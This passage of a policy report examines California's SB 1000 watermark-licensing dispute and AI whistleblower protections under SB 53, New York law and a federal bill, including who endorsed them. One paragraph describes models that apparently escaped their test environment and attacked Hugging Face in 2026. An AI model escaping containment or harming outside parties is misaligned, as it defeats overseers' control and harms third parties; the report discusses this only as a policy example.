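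The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, disagreed strongly. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, argued on its behalf that the companies had misrepresented how these licences work. The dispute involves both permissive and copyleft licences. Permissive licences, such as the MIT and Apache licences, let people do almost anything with a work. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.

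Kühn wrote that permissive licences are irrevocable but allow a distributor to add terms, so a company could publish a model under the MIT licence with an extra condition about marks. That would let the company obey the law when it publishes a new model. But a licence that ends when someone removes a particular feature restricts how people may modify the work, so it probably wouldn't meet the usual definition of open source.

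The conflict is sharper for models that developers have already published. The Apache licence grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Black Forest Labs released the image generator FLUX.1 schnell under it in 2024. If a user disabled marks in a copy, nothing in the licence would let the company withdraw permission, so GitHub was right about this case.

Kühn relies on two clauses of the GPL. One ends the licence of anyone who violates its terms, which shows that free software licences can already be terminated. But the GPL lets people modify a program as they wish, so a user who disables the marks and otherwise follows the licence hasn't violated it. The other, section 12 of version 3, applies when an outside obligation conflicts with the licence. A person who cannot satisfy both may not distribute the program ("may not convey it at all").

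Kühn concludes that the GPL already covers a law like this one, because everyone from the original company down would have to stop distributing the system. This resolves the legal contradiction but offers little reassurance to someone who wants to publish a model. As a fallback, Kühn suggests adding a term under section 7 of the GPL. That section permits only certain kinds of extra restriction, such as a requirement to preserve legal notices, and lets recipients remove any others. A rule against disabling marks is not clearly one of the permitted kinds.

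Kühn also considered the whole argument moot because the systems in question are not free software, and many run on company servers behind a thin interface. The Software Freedom Conservancy similarly claims in a template letter for supporters, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), that none of the companies releases an "end-to-end" generative system under an open-source licence. This may be true if an end-to-end system includes its training data, but the Apache licence is irrevocable whether or not the developer has published that data. Kühn complained that GitHub had not named any model that the law would affect, but FLUX.1 schnell appears to be one. If a public download counts as licensing to a third party, as the bill's wording suggests, Black Forest Labs could not have kept offering it under the plain Apache licence.

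GitHub still exaggerated the practical effect. The bill required a provider to terminate a licence only if it knew that an identifiable licensee had broken the rules, and most people who download a model are anonymous. The requirement to put new terms in every licence was the larger problem, because it applied even if no licensee broke the rules.

Other civil-society groups also disagreed with the coalition. WITNESS (2026), which helps people record and preserve video evidence, supported the bill in August, found the Conservancy's analysis persuasive and asked legislators to keep the termination clause. It argued that marks often disappear after a provider hands over its system, and that the public will learn to ignore marks if only some AI content carries them. GitHub answered that the law already covers people who modify and deploy systems. That answer works for someone who offers an altered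 generator to the public, but less well for someone who strips the marks from a private copy and posts large numbers of fakes on social media. The termination clause would not have helped much in that case either, because providers will seldom know who that person is.

### What became law

SB 1000 became law and took effect on September 30, 2026. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), requires a provider to tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants a licence. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it can either terminate the licence or notify the licensee within 72 hours. A notified licensee must repair the system or stop using it, and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General.

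This gave the coalition most of what it wanted. A developer can comply without changing or ending an Apache licence, because the statute now imposes the duty to stop using a non-compliant system. However, the law requires more than the European-style documentation GitHub had proposed, because developers may have to report their users to the state.

The final law also dropped the million-user threshold, which may matter more to open developers than the licence clause did. Anyone who publishes an image generator that Californians can use must now build in marks that are "extraordinarily difficult to remove", but someone who has the model's weights can often skip the step that adds them. The law requires marks only as far as technically feasible, which probably protects the original developer. Still, a hobbyist facing a penalty of $5,000 a day might not want to rely on that.

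AB 853, a 2025 law, prohibits sites that host models from knowingly offering systems that do not add the required marks. The rule takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Without the user threshold, it could apply to a huge number of small image models on Hugging Face, and a disclosure law would then in effect restrict which models people can publish there. GitHub's announcement mentions neither the threshold nor the hosting rule.

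### Features that provoke opposition

Four features might explain why critics objected to these bills after not objecting to SB 53. The table compares the version of AB 412 that EFF criticised in June with the version of SB 1000 that GitHub's coalition criticised.

| Feature | AB 412 | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| No size threshold | Present, and EFF objected | Present, but GitHub did not mention it |
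| Downstream duty | Absent | Present, and GitHub objected |
| Information that is costly or impossible to gather | Present, and EFF objected | Mostly absent |
| Use of disclosures by private litigants | Present, and EFF objected | Absent, since only public lawyers can enforce it |

The lack of a size threshold seems to matter mainly when a duty is expensive. EFF's two-person start-up example depends on the cost of searching for copyrighted works. Under SB 1000, a small provider can direct users to someone else's verification tool instead of building its own. AB 2013 has no user threshold either, and business opponents of AB 412 cited that law as a reason California did not need another one on training data. A threshold would not have resolved all of EFF's objections, because those about fair use and federal courts apply to large companies too.

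GitHub's coalition objected to the bill because it imposed a duty concerning downstream use, even though it ruled out monitoring. Similar duties had drawn objections to SB 1047 and RAISE. But EFF also opposed AB 412, which had no such duty and required developers to disclose information about their own training data.

EFF and GitHub both objected to a legal duty that they believed an honest developer could not carry out. EFF thought developers could not identify every registered work, and GitHub thought they could not revoke an irrevocable licence. The difficulty of gathering information explains EFF's position well but hardly explains GitHub's, because a provider knows its own name, the version of its system and the time.

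AB 412 would let copyright owners sue developers who don't answer their requests, and owners could also use the answers in copyright cases. Legislators could remove the first kind of lawsuit by leaving enforcement to the Attorney General, but artists wanted the bill so that they could use the answers in court. Critics also objected to SB 1000, a disclosure law that involves neither kind of lawsuit.

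With only two bills, it is hard to tell whether these features or the groups' own interests explain the complaints. EFF has long fought expansive copyright claims, and GitHub and Hugging Face depend on licences that users can trust. SB 53 fits the pattern, since it has size thresholds, creates no private right to sue over disclosure and mostly requires developers to disclose information about their own work. A new version of AB 412 with a revenue threshold and public enforcement would be a better test. It would address EFF's complaints about small developers, but EFF might still oppose it for helping copyright owners to sue.

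## How do whistleblower protections for AI company employees work?

A company's published account of its safety tests may be false or incomplete, and often only its employees can tell. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports. Whether a report is protected depends on who makes it, what it is about and who receives it. If it fails the law's requirements on any of these points, the employer may be free to fire the person who made it.

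### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects those who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking the law and who report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. In older industries, many serious hazards are also legal violations, so the law covers reports about them. For example, a mechanic who reports that an airline skipped a required inspection is reporting a violation.

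SB 53's sponsors argued that AI is different because so few laws apply to it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Suppose a company learned in 2024 that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent and released it anyway. That decision might not have broken any law, in which case an employee who reported it could not have relied on section 1102.5.

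*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a similar gap in federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if nobody has broken the law, but it protects only government employees. Private employees have a patchwork of statutes for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing. The statutes for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. A law protecting AI employees who report legal but dangerous conduct would therefore have precedents.

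Contracts make the gap worse. The sponsors wrote that companies often use broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which forbid employees to reveal information or criticise the company. These may cover almost everything the law doesn't explicitly allow employees to report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed transparency rules with Dean Ball, left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and so risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company backed down after the press covered the dispute. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, told a Senate hearing in September that departing employees lost their equity if they didn't sign. They also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was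 silent by choice.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's agreements the same year, according to Grassley's office.

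Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but most of the laws that followed protect only reports to officials and managers.

### How SB 53 changed before it passed

The table compares the early text of SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), with the enacted law. The whistleblower terms the Senate Judiciary Committee described in April were essentially the same as those in the March text.

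| Element | Early 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Reportable danger | A risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "specific and substantial danger" from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
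| Reportable misconduct | False or misleading statements about managing such risks | Any violation of SB 53's disclosure rules |
| What employers may not use to silence people | Rules and policies | Rules, policies and contracts |
| Anonymous internal channel | Every developer under the bill | Large frontier developers only |

Legislators narrowed the section heavily between September 2 and 5, 2025, about a week before the final vote. A representative of one of the bill's sponsors told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity. But the enacted text is broader in two ways. Employees can report any breach of the disclosure rules, not just false statements, and the ban on gagging employees explicitly covers contracts.

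### Who may report, and what

The phrase "covered employee" is the main source of uncertainty. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes two readings. On the broader reading, the term could cover anyone who works on information security, because a critical safety incident can include a theft of model weights that causes a loss of property, and these employees might be responsible for addressing that risk. On the narrower reading, it covers only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct, so employees may have to make a report without knowing whether they are covered.

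Narrow definitions of who is covered have caused problems before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that senators later complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover employees of subsidiaries.

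SB 53's exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to count them as an employee. Outside evaluators, whose employer has an agreement with the developer, have a weaker case.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The definition of a reportable danger depends on a "foreseeable and material risk", so the law protects a warning made in time to prevent a disaster. The San Francisco Public Press claims that the law protects few reports made before harm has occurred, but this seems to confuse that definition with the one for a "critical safety incident". SB 53 uses the latter to define which employees it covers, and several kinds of incident do require harm.

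The high threshold for harm is a more serious problem. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people would apparently not qualify. A model that endangered hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify either, because the deaths must arise from a single incident. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful activity can still be deadly, as American nuclear tests in Nevada were.

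The employee doesn't have to prove any of this. SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. Luskin argues that the law departs from the usual standard by demanding more than a good-faith belief, but this is somewhat misleading because California's general whistleblower law also requires reasonable cause. Still, it is hard to form a reasonable belief about whether a new kind of accident would injure 30 people or 60, so a cautious employee might say nothing.

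### Where a report can go

Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. "Attorney General" almost certainly means California's rather than the federal one, because the same statute requires the Attorney General to send annual reports to the state legislature, though Luskin finds the term unclear. Whether Congress counts as a "federal authority" is less certain.

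LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to act on a report when a company has created a danger without breaking the law. The Attorney General can pass the report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The report is exempt from public-records requests, which protects sensitive details but also means the public may never learn of the warning.

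Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused in the report. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes, according to the bill's sponsors, so this part of the law mostly formalised existing practice.

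The reporting channel may not keep employees anonymous. If only eight people knew about a test, a manager could probably guess who complained, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid trying to find out. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI warns that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

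### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for complaining. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

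Under SB 53, an employee in this kind of dispute must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even without the report. If a manager complained about an employee's work only after the employee had contacted the Attorney General, the company would probably struggle to meet that standard. The rule might not have helped the OpenAI executive, though, because child-safety concerns don't necessarily involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53.

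Under SB 53, a court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up without an order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

Luskin complains that SB 53 does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it permits agreements sending disputes to private arbitration. LawAI believes employees could still claim damages in a retaliation suit, and the statute preserves remedies under other state laws. Compensation is therefore probably uncertain rather than unavailable. The state's fine for retaliation is a small deterrent because it is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

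SB 53 would stop a company from using an exit agreement to keep a covered employee from contacting the Attorney General. It does not clearly stop a company from taking back equity from a former employee who criticises the company in public, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI.

### An engineer finds a concealed result

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer works on making training faster and has no safety duties. She opens a shared folder and finds a test in which the company's newest model gave expert help with making a biological weapon. The company has just claimed in a published transparency report that its tests found no such ability.

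She is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53's special protection for reports of danger doesn't apply to her. SB 53 helps her mainly by making it illegal for the company to knowingly publish a false statement about catastrophic risk, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. The enacted text in AGORA expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees. She could report the violation to the Attorney General, another government agency or her manager, and LawAI says the same burden of proof would apply if the company retaliated.

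If the engineer finds the result a month before release, when the company has published nothing about the model, she may have no violation to report yet unless the company has broken a promise in its frontier AI framework. A safety team member who found the same result could report the danger to the Attorney General under SB 53, but the engineer would have no clear protection under either statute. She might still have a claim under California's common-law rule against firings that violate public policy, which Luskin thinks gives AI employees significant rights.

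This gap is especially serious for open-weight models because a warning after release comes too late to keep the weights private. The engineer also could not safely post the test result online because neither statute explicitly protects public disclosure.

### The federal bill

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It has no computation or revenue threshold, so it would cover a two-person start-up or a non-profit lab as well as OpenAI. Employers' main duty would be not to retaliate, and they would not have to set up an internal reporting channel. This is a much lighter burden than the copyright searches proposed in California's AB 412 would have been.

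People could report three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

AI company employees could take their concerns to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or someone at the company with authority to act. An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. A successful employee would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. Employers could not use contracts to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

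OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the federal bill differs from SB 53. Suppose an employee had warned officials beforehand that the models might escape their test environment. To report this as a danger under SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe far worse than the actual attack. The federal bill sets no minimum level of harm, so the employee would have had a better chance of protection under it.

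Gitau and colleagues, who work on AI whistleblowing, support the bill but want to remove the phrase about a failure to respond appropriately. They argue that an employee would have to show both the danger and the company's poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. They may overstate the burden, since the bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition. An employee could be wrong about the company's response and still be protected. Even so, company lawyers could argue over the phrase, and existing federal whistleblower law works without it.

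The federal bill has some larger gaps. It does not cover violations of state law, so a report that a company had broken SB 53 would qualify only if it also revealed a danger or a breach of federal law. It does not clearly cover researchers at independent organisations that test models for a developer. Gitau and colleagues also want explicit protection for equity and for immigration status, because an employee on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. SB 53 is more explicit than the federal bill about court orders to stop retaliation during a case.

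Congress has not enacted the bill. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House version to the Committee on Education and Workforce. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records no further activity on the Senate version. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, partly because Congress has to pass a defence bill every year. A House discussion draft from the same month, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation.

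### New York and Europe

New York relies on its general whistleblower law to protect AI employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It is separate from the RAISE Act, so Governor Hochul's rewrite of RAISE left this protection in place. RAISE no longer bars risky releases, so an employee could not report one as a violation of that act but could still report it as such a danger.

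| | California's general law | SB 53's whistleblower section | New York's general law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees outside safety roles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangers that break no law | No | Catastrophic risks only | Yes | Yes |
| In force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law, which already applies to every industry, protects reports of significant harm to even one person. By this comparison, California's AI-specific section is narrower.

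The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI and one might stay silent to protect the other's job.

### Use so far

California has not yet published a count of reports under SB 53, but starting in January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about them. The first figures may be small because few people could use the new section at first. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that met the definition of a frontier developer, and only OpenAI was known to be large enough to need an anonymous channel. A low count could also mean that employees saw few dangers, were afraid to report them, or did not think the law covered them.

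The best-known warnings have come from people who left their companies and spoke publicly. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill in September 2026, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned. SB 53 might have protected that researcher for reporting confidentially to the Attorney General, but it does not explicitly protect public disclosures.

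## Do whistleblower protections win support from all sides?

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought its whistleblower section was close to ideal. EFF, Mozilla and the R Street coalition did not object to whistleblower protection in their letters about the bill, and members of both parties in Congress have since sponsored a federal version. Whistleblower protection is therefore the AI rule that everyone is most likely to accept.

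### Why it should suit open-source critics

A ban on punishing whistleblowers puts no conditions on publishing a model's weights and doesn't make the developer responsible for what others do with them. It applies only to employers, so it places no duties on volunteers who build a model together. Even a small non-profit lab could comply with the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act simply by not retaliating against its employees.

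The rule should also appeal to people who distrust closed labs. Researchers can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, but they often have to rely on employees to learn what happens inside a closed company. Testing a model would not reveal, for example, whether a company gave users access to it without approval. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft did this in 2022, when it gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

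Supporters of open release might have one reservation, which is that an employee could use these protections to tell officials that a planned open-weight release was dangerous. Whistleblower laws don't let officials block the release, but such warnings could help persuade legislators to give them that power.

Meta has more reason than Mozilla to be cautious about whistleblower protections. It publishes the weights of its Llama models, but it has fought former employees who criticised it. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a book about the company, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* The federal bill would not protect someone for publishing a book, but it would stop AI companies from forcing whistleblowers' retaliation claims into arbitration.

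### Who endorsed the federal bill

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office.

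In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists the signers, which include whistleblower groups such as the Government Accountability Project and The Signals Network, and AI safety groups such as Encode. Labour, consumer and youth groups also signed. The bill's broad scope probably helped attract them, since it could protect an employee who reported that a chatbot was endangering children.

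Three of the signers are digital-rights groups: the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Public Knowledge and Demand Progress. CDT's signature is the most informative because the group had joined Mozilla in 2024 in urging "great caution" about regulating the publication of model weights, and a year later it publicly supported a new legal duty for AI companies. Public Knowledge supported protecting whistleblowers but later opposed a disclosure bill, California's AB 412 on copyrighted training data.

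The table compares the federal letter with the list of SB 53's supporters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September 2025.

| Group | Signed the federal letter | Listed as supporting SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | No |
| Public Knowledge | Yes | No |
| Demand Progress | Yes | No |
| Oakland Privacy | No | Yes |
| Center for Digital Democracy | No | Yes |
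| EFF | No | No |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI | No | No |

No digital-rights group in the table backed both measures. This may be partly because Oakland Privacy works in California and CDT works mainly in Washington. The leading open-source organisations backed neither. A shortage of staff explains this less well than it did for SB 53, because signing someone else's letter takes little work. But the organisers may never have asked Mozilla or Hugging Face to sign.

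None of the 22 signers is mainly a press-freedom group, which is unsurprising because the bill protects employees who go to officials or managers, not to journalists. The source-protection programme of ExposeFacts, a group that supports whistleblowers and journalism, later signed a letter on AI whistleblowers, but it was about state laws.

### What the developers did

No AI developer signed the June letter. The Markup reported in August 2024 that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent California legislators long letters about SB 1047 but had said little about its whistleblower section. Google declined to comment on the section, and Meta did not make its policy lead available. OpenAI replied that its own policy protected employees' right to raise issues. The companies and their allies focused on the bill's testing requirements and its effect on start-ups and open-source releases.

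Their silence could mean that they didn't mind the section, or that they didn't want to be seen attacking it when the press had just exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Meta may also have been responding to the earlier, weaker version, since it wrote in June, the same month an Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections.

Companies can also leave unpopular arguments to their trade groups. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped draft AI laws, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that technology lobbyists sometimes hide behind industry groups, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

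Anthropic took clearer positions. In an August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. Transformer reports that the company criticised the bill's whistleblower protections even while backing it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's contents. The protections in SB 53 were much narrower by then, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't show that it would accept broad ones.

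Some companies have also acted voluntarily. OpenAI published its whistleblower policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was about to publish one in December 2025. OpenAI later revised its policy, and Drew observes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that this could put pressure on other companies. However, OpenAI's 2024 policy sent complaints to the company's legal team, which would also defend the company against them.

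Other companies have been less welcoming. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), said that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish such policies.

### Business objections to SB 53

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to SB 53's whistleblower section in September 2025. They argued that California already had strong whistleblower laws and that a special standard for one industry would set a poor precedent and cause confusion. Existing law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, which gives employers and employees a clear standard. SB 53 would instead protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger", which the groups considered too subjective, especially in research,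 where experts may disagree about what is risky.

Whistleblower laws for a single industry are common, though. A California law protects health-care workers and patients who report unsafe conditions, even if those conditions are legal, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Sayidali and colleagues argue that whistleblower laws work best when legislators tailor them to the ways an industry silences its employees, as they did for finance after the 2008 crisis.

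The trade groups also overstate what existing law covers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the lack of protection for reports of serious but legal dangers the most important gap in California's general whistleblower statute. The groups cited another state law that protects people who report unsafe working conditions, but it would hardly cover reports about a model that endangers people outside the workplace. They also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but that law is about fraud.

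That last example also undermines their complaint about subjective terms, because the groups found a phrase too vague in one law but approved of almost the same phrase in another. Courts have applied the phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), sent to the governor's working group that April, recommended using such familiar language.

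The trade groups have a point about "catastrophic risk", the term SB 53 adds to the familiar phrase, because courts have no experience judging such a risk. But this uncertainty mainly hurts employees, and the clearer rule the groups prefer, which covers only reports of illegal conduct, would remove the protection for reporting dangers that are legal.

None of the three groups had registered opposition to the April version of SB 53, although its whistleblower section was broader than the one they later criticised. Perhaps they objected to the section all along but did not think it was enough reason by itself to oppose the bill.

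### Side effects

*More on SB 53*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, makes a different criticism. It reports that some people called SB 53 the "Can't Fire AI Doomers Act", and argues that the law could protect any covered employee from being laid off. An employee who expected to lose their job could file a weak whistleblower claim and ask a judge to block the firing while the case continued. An appeal would not suspend the judge's order, so the company might have to keep the employee for months or pay them to settle.

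This could happen, but probably not often, because SB 53's whistleblower section excludes most staff. The employee would also need some evidence connecting the firing to a report. If a company drew up a layoff list on Monday and an employee on it contacted the Attorney General on Wednesday, the dated list would be strong evidence that the report did not cause the layoff.

The essay proposes safeguards. Employees would have to show an initial link between the report and the firing, and emergency orders could restore a job or salary but not interfere with the company's operations. It also suggests making employees post a bond, or pay the company's legal fees if a claim is clearly baseless. The limit on emergency orders seems reasonable. A bond would deter false claims, but also honest employees who had just lost their salary.

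SB 53 requires quarterly briefings on whistleblower reports for officers and directors. The essay also warns that shareholders could use those briefings in a later lawsuit to argue that the board knew of a danger and ignored it. Companies might therefore focus on legal protection instead of fixing problems. The essay recommends sending reports to a board committee, passing only important ones to the full board, and keeping the summaries confidential in most lawsuits.

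A committee could handle minor complaints well. Confidentiality is harder to justify, because a court should probably be able to find out if directors ignored a serious warning. But even this critic, who thinks SB 53's costs exceed its benefits, wants legislators to keep the whistleblower protections and adjust them.

### Complaints that SB 53 protects too few people

Some of SB 53's early supporters were disappointed for the opposite reason. Margaux Ewen, who directs The Signals Network's whistleblower protection programme, told the San Francisco Public Press that the group found the narrower definition of a whistleblower "concerning". The group favours the broadest possible definition, to protect both employees and the public.

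Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had backed the early draft of SB 53 partly because of its whistleblower provisions, which it wanted to be "fairly broad and fairly standard". She complained that an employee would now need a "crystal ball" to predict how much damage a risk would cause. She said the bill would be "nowhere near good enough" if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed.

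The committee still listed both groups as supporters in September, but it compiled that list within days of the amendments, so the list makes them look more satisfied than they were. Rosenberg's comments also help explain the position of Oakland Privacy, a digital-rights group. It wanted a stronger whistleblower rule for AI companies, which is better evidence of agreement than silence would be.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly against their employers. He also took companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously. But limiting where people may send confidential information, as SB 53 already does, could address those concerns without excluding contractors.

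Whistleblower advocates have similar reservations about the federal bill. AIWI (2026) wants Congress to pass it but would prefer a version that also protects people who go public if reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Employers would probably resist this more than any other change, because it would let employees take confidential information to the press.

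### Is the support cheap?

Most of the federal bill's supporters would give up nothing if it passed. A consumer group, for example, would not have to meet the duty it endorses for AI companies. Similarly, Mozilla said nothing about SB 1047's whistleblower section, which would not have applied to Mozilla.

These groups may sincerely support the protections even though the rules would place little burden on them. CDT and Oakland Privacy have both opposed or questioned other AI rules that wouldn't have affected them, so they don't endorse everything that burdens someone else. They had also seen OpenAI use financial pressure to silence departing employees, which gives a group that defends free expression a good reason to want a law.

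Support is weaker among AI companies, which would bear most of the burden. Senator Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic before legislators narrowed SB 53's whistleblower section, but the published records don't show who asked for which change. MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* quotes Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who expected some companies to want to "take the battery out of that alarm system".

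Support in Congress has been broad but not very strong. Members can sponsor a popular bill without doing much to pass it. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the Senate bill had six cosponsors by June 2026, only one more than Grassley had announced when he introduced it, and the committee had not acted on it.

### Has it led to cooperation on other rules?

At least seven of the 22 organisations that signed the federal letter also supported SB 53 that September, including Encode, The Signals Network and the Young People's Alliance. All seven were AI safety, youth or whistleblower groups. The digital-rights groups CDT, Public Knowledge and Demand Progress shared their support for whistleblowers but did not join them in campaigning for disclosure through SB 53. They may have left the bill to Californian groups because it was a state measure.

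The bill's sponsors disagree about most other AI policy. Hawley proposed licensing powerful models in 2023. Obernolte was the driving force behind a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, according to LawAI. They can support the same whistleblower bill because it doesn't settle who should regulate AI or whether models need a licence.

In December 2025, whistleblower groups, including the National Whistleblower Center (2025) and at least four other signers of the June letter, urged Congress to reject any measure that would override state AI laws. They argued that losing these laws would remove protections whistleblowers needed. This put them in direct conflict with Obernolte over state laws, even though they supported his whistleblower bill.

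Obernolte has since tried to combine the two policies. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would protect whistleblowers and override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft shows members of both parties working together on a wider AI law, but it ties whistleblower protections to the override of state laws, so some of the strongest advocates of those protections have reason to reject it.

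## Is liability after harm acceptable to those who release open models?

A whistleblower law costs an open developer almost nothing as long as the developer doesn't punish anyone for speaking up. Liability could cost far more, because the damages from a single disaster could exceed everything the developer owns. But a liability rule lets developers publish models without permission, and Jeremy Howard, a leading opponent of licensing, accepted in 2023 that negligent developers should pay. Whether others who release models would agree depends mostly on how much care the law expects of them and who pays when someone else uses their model to commit a crime.

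### Damages and fines

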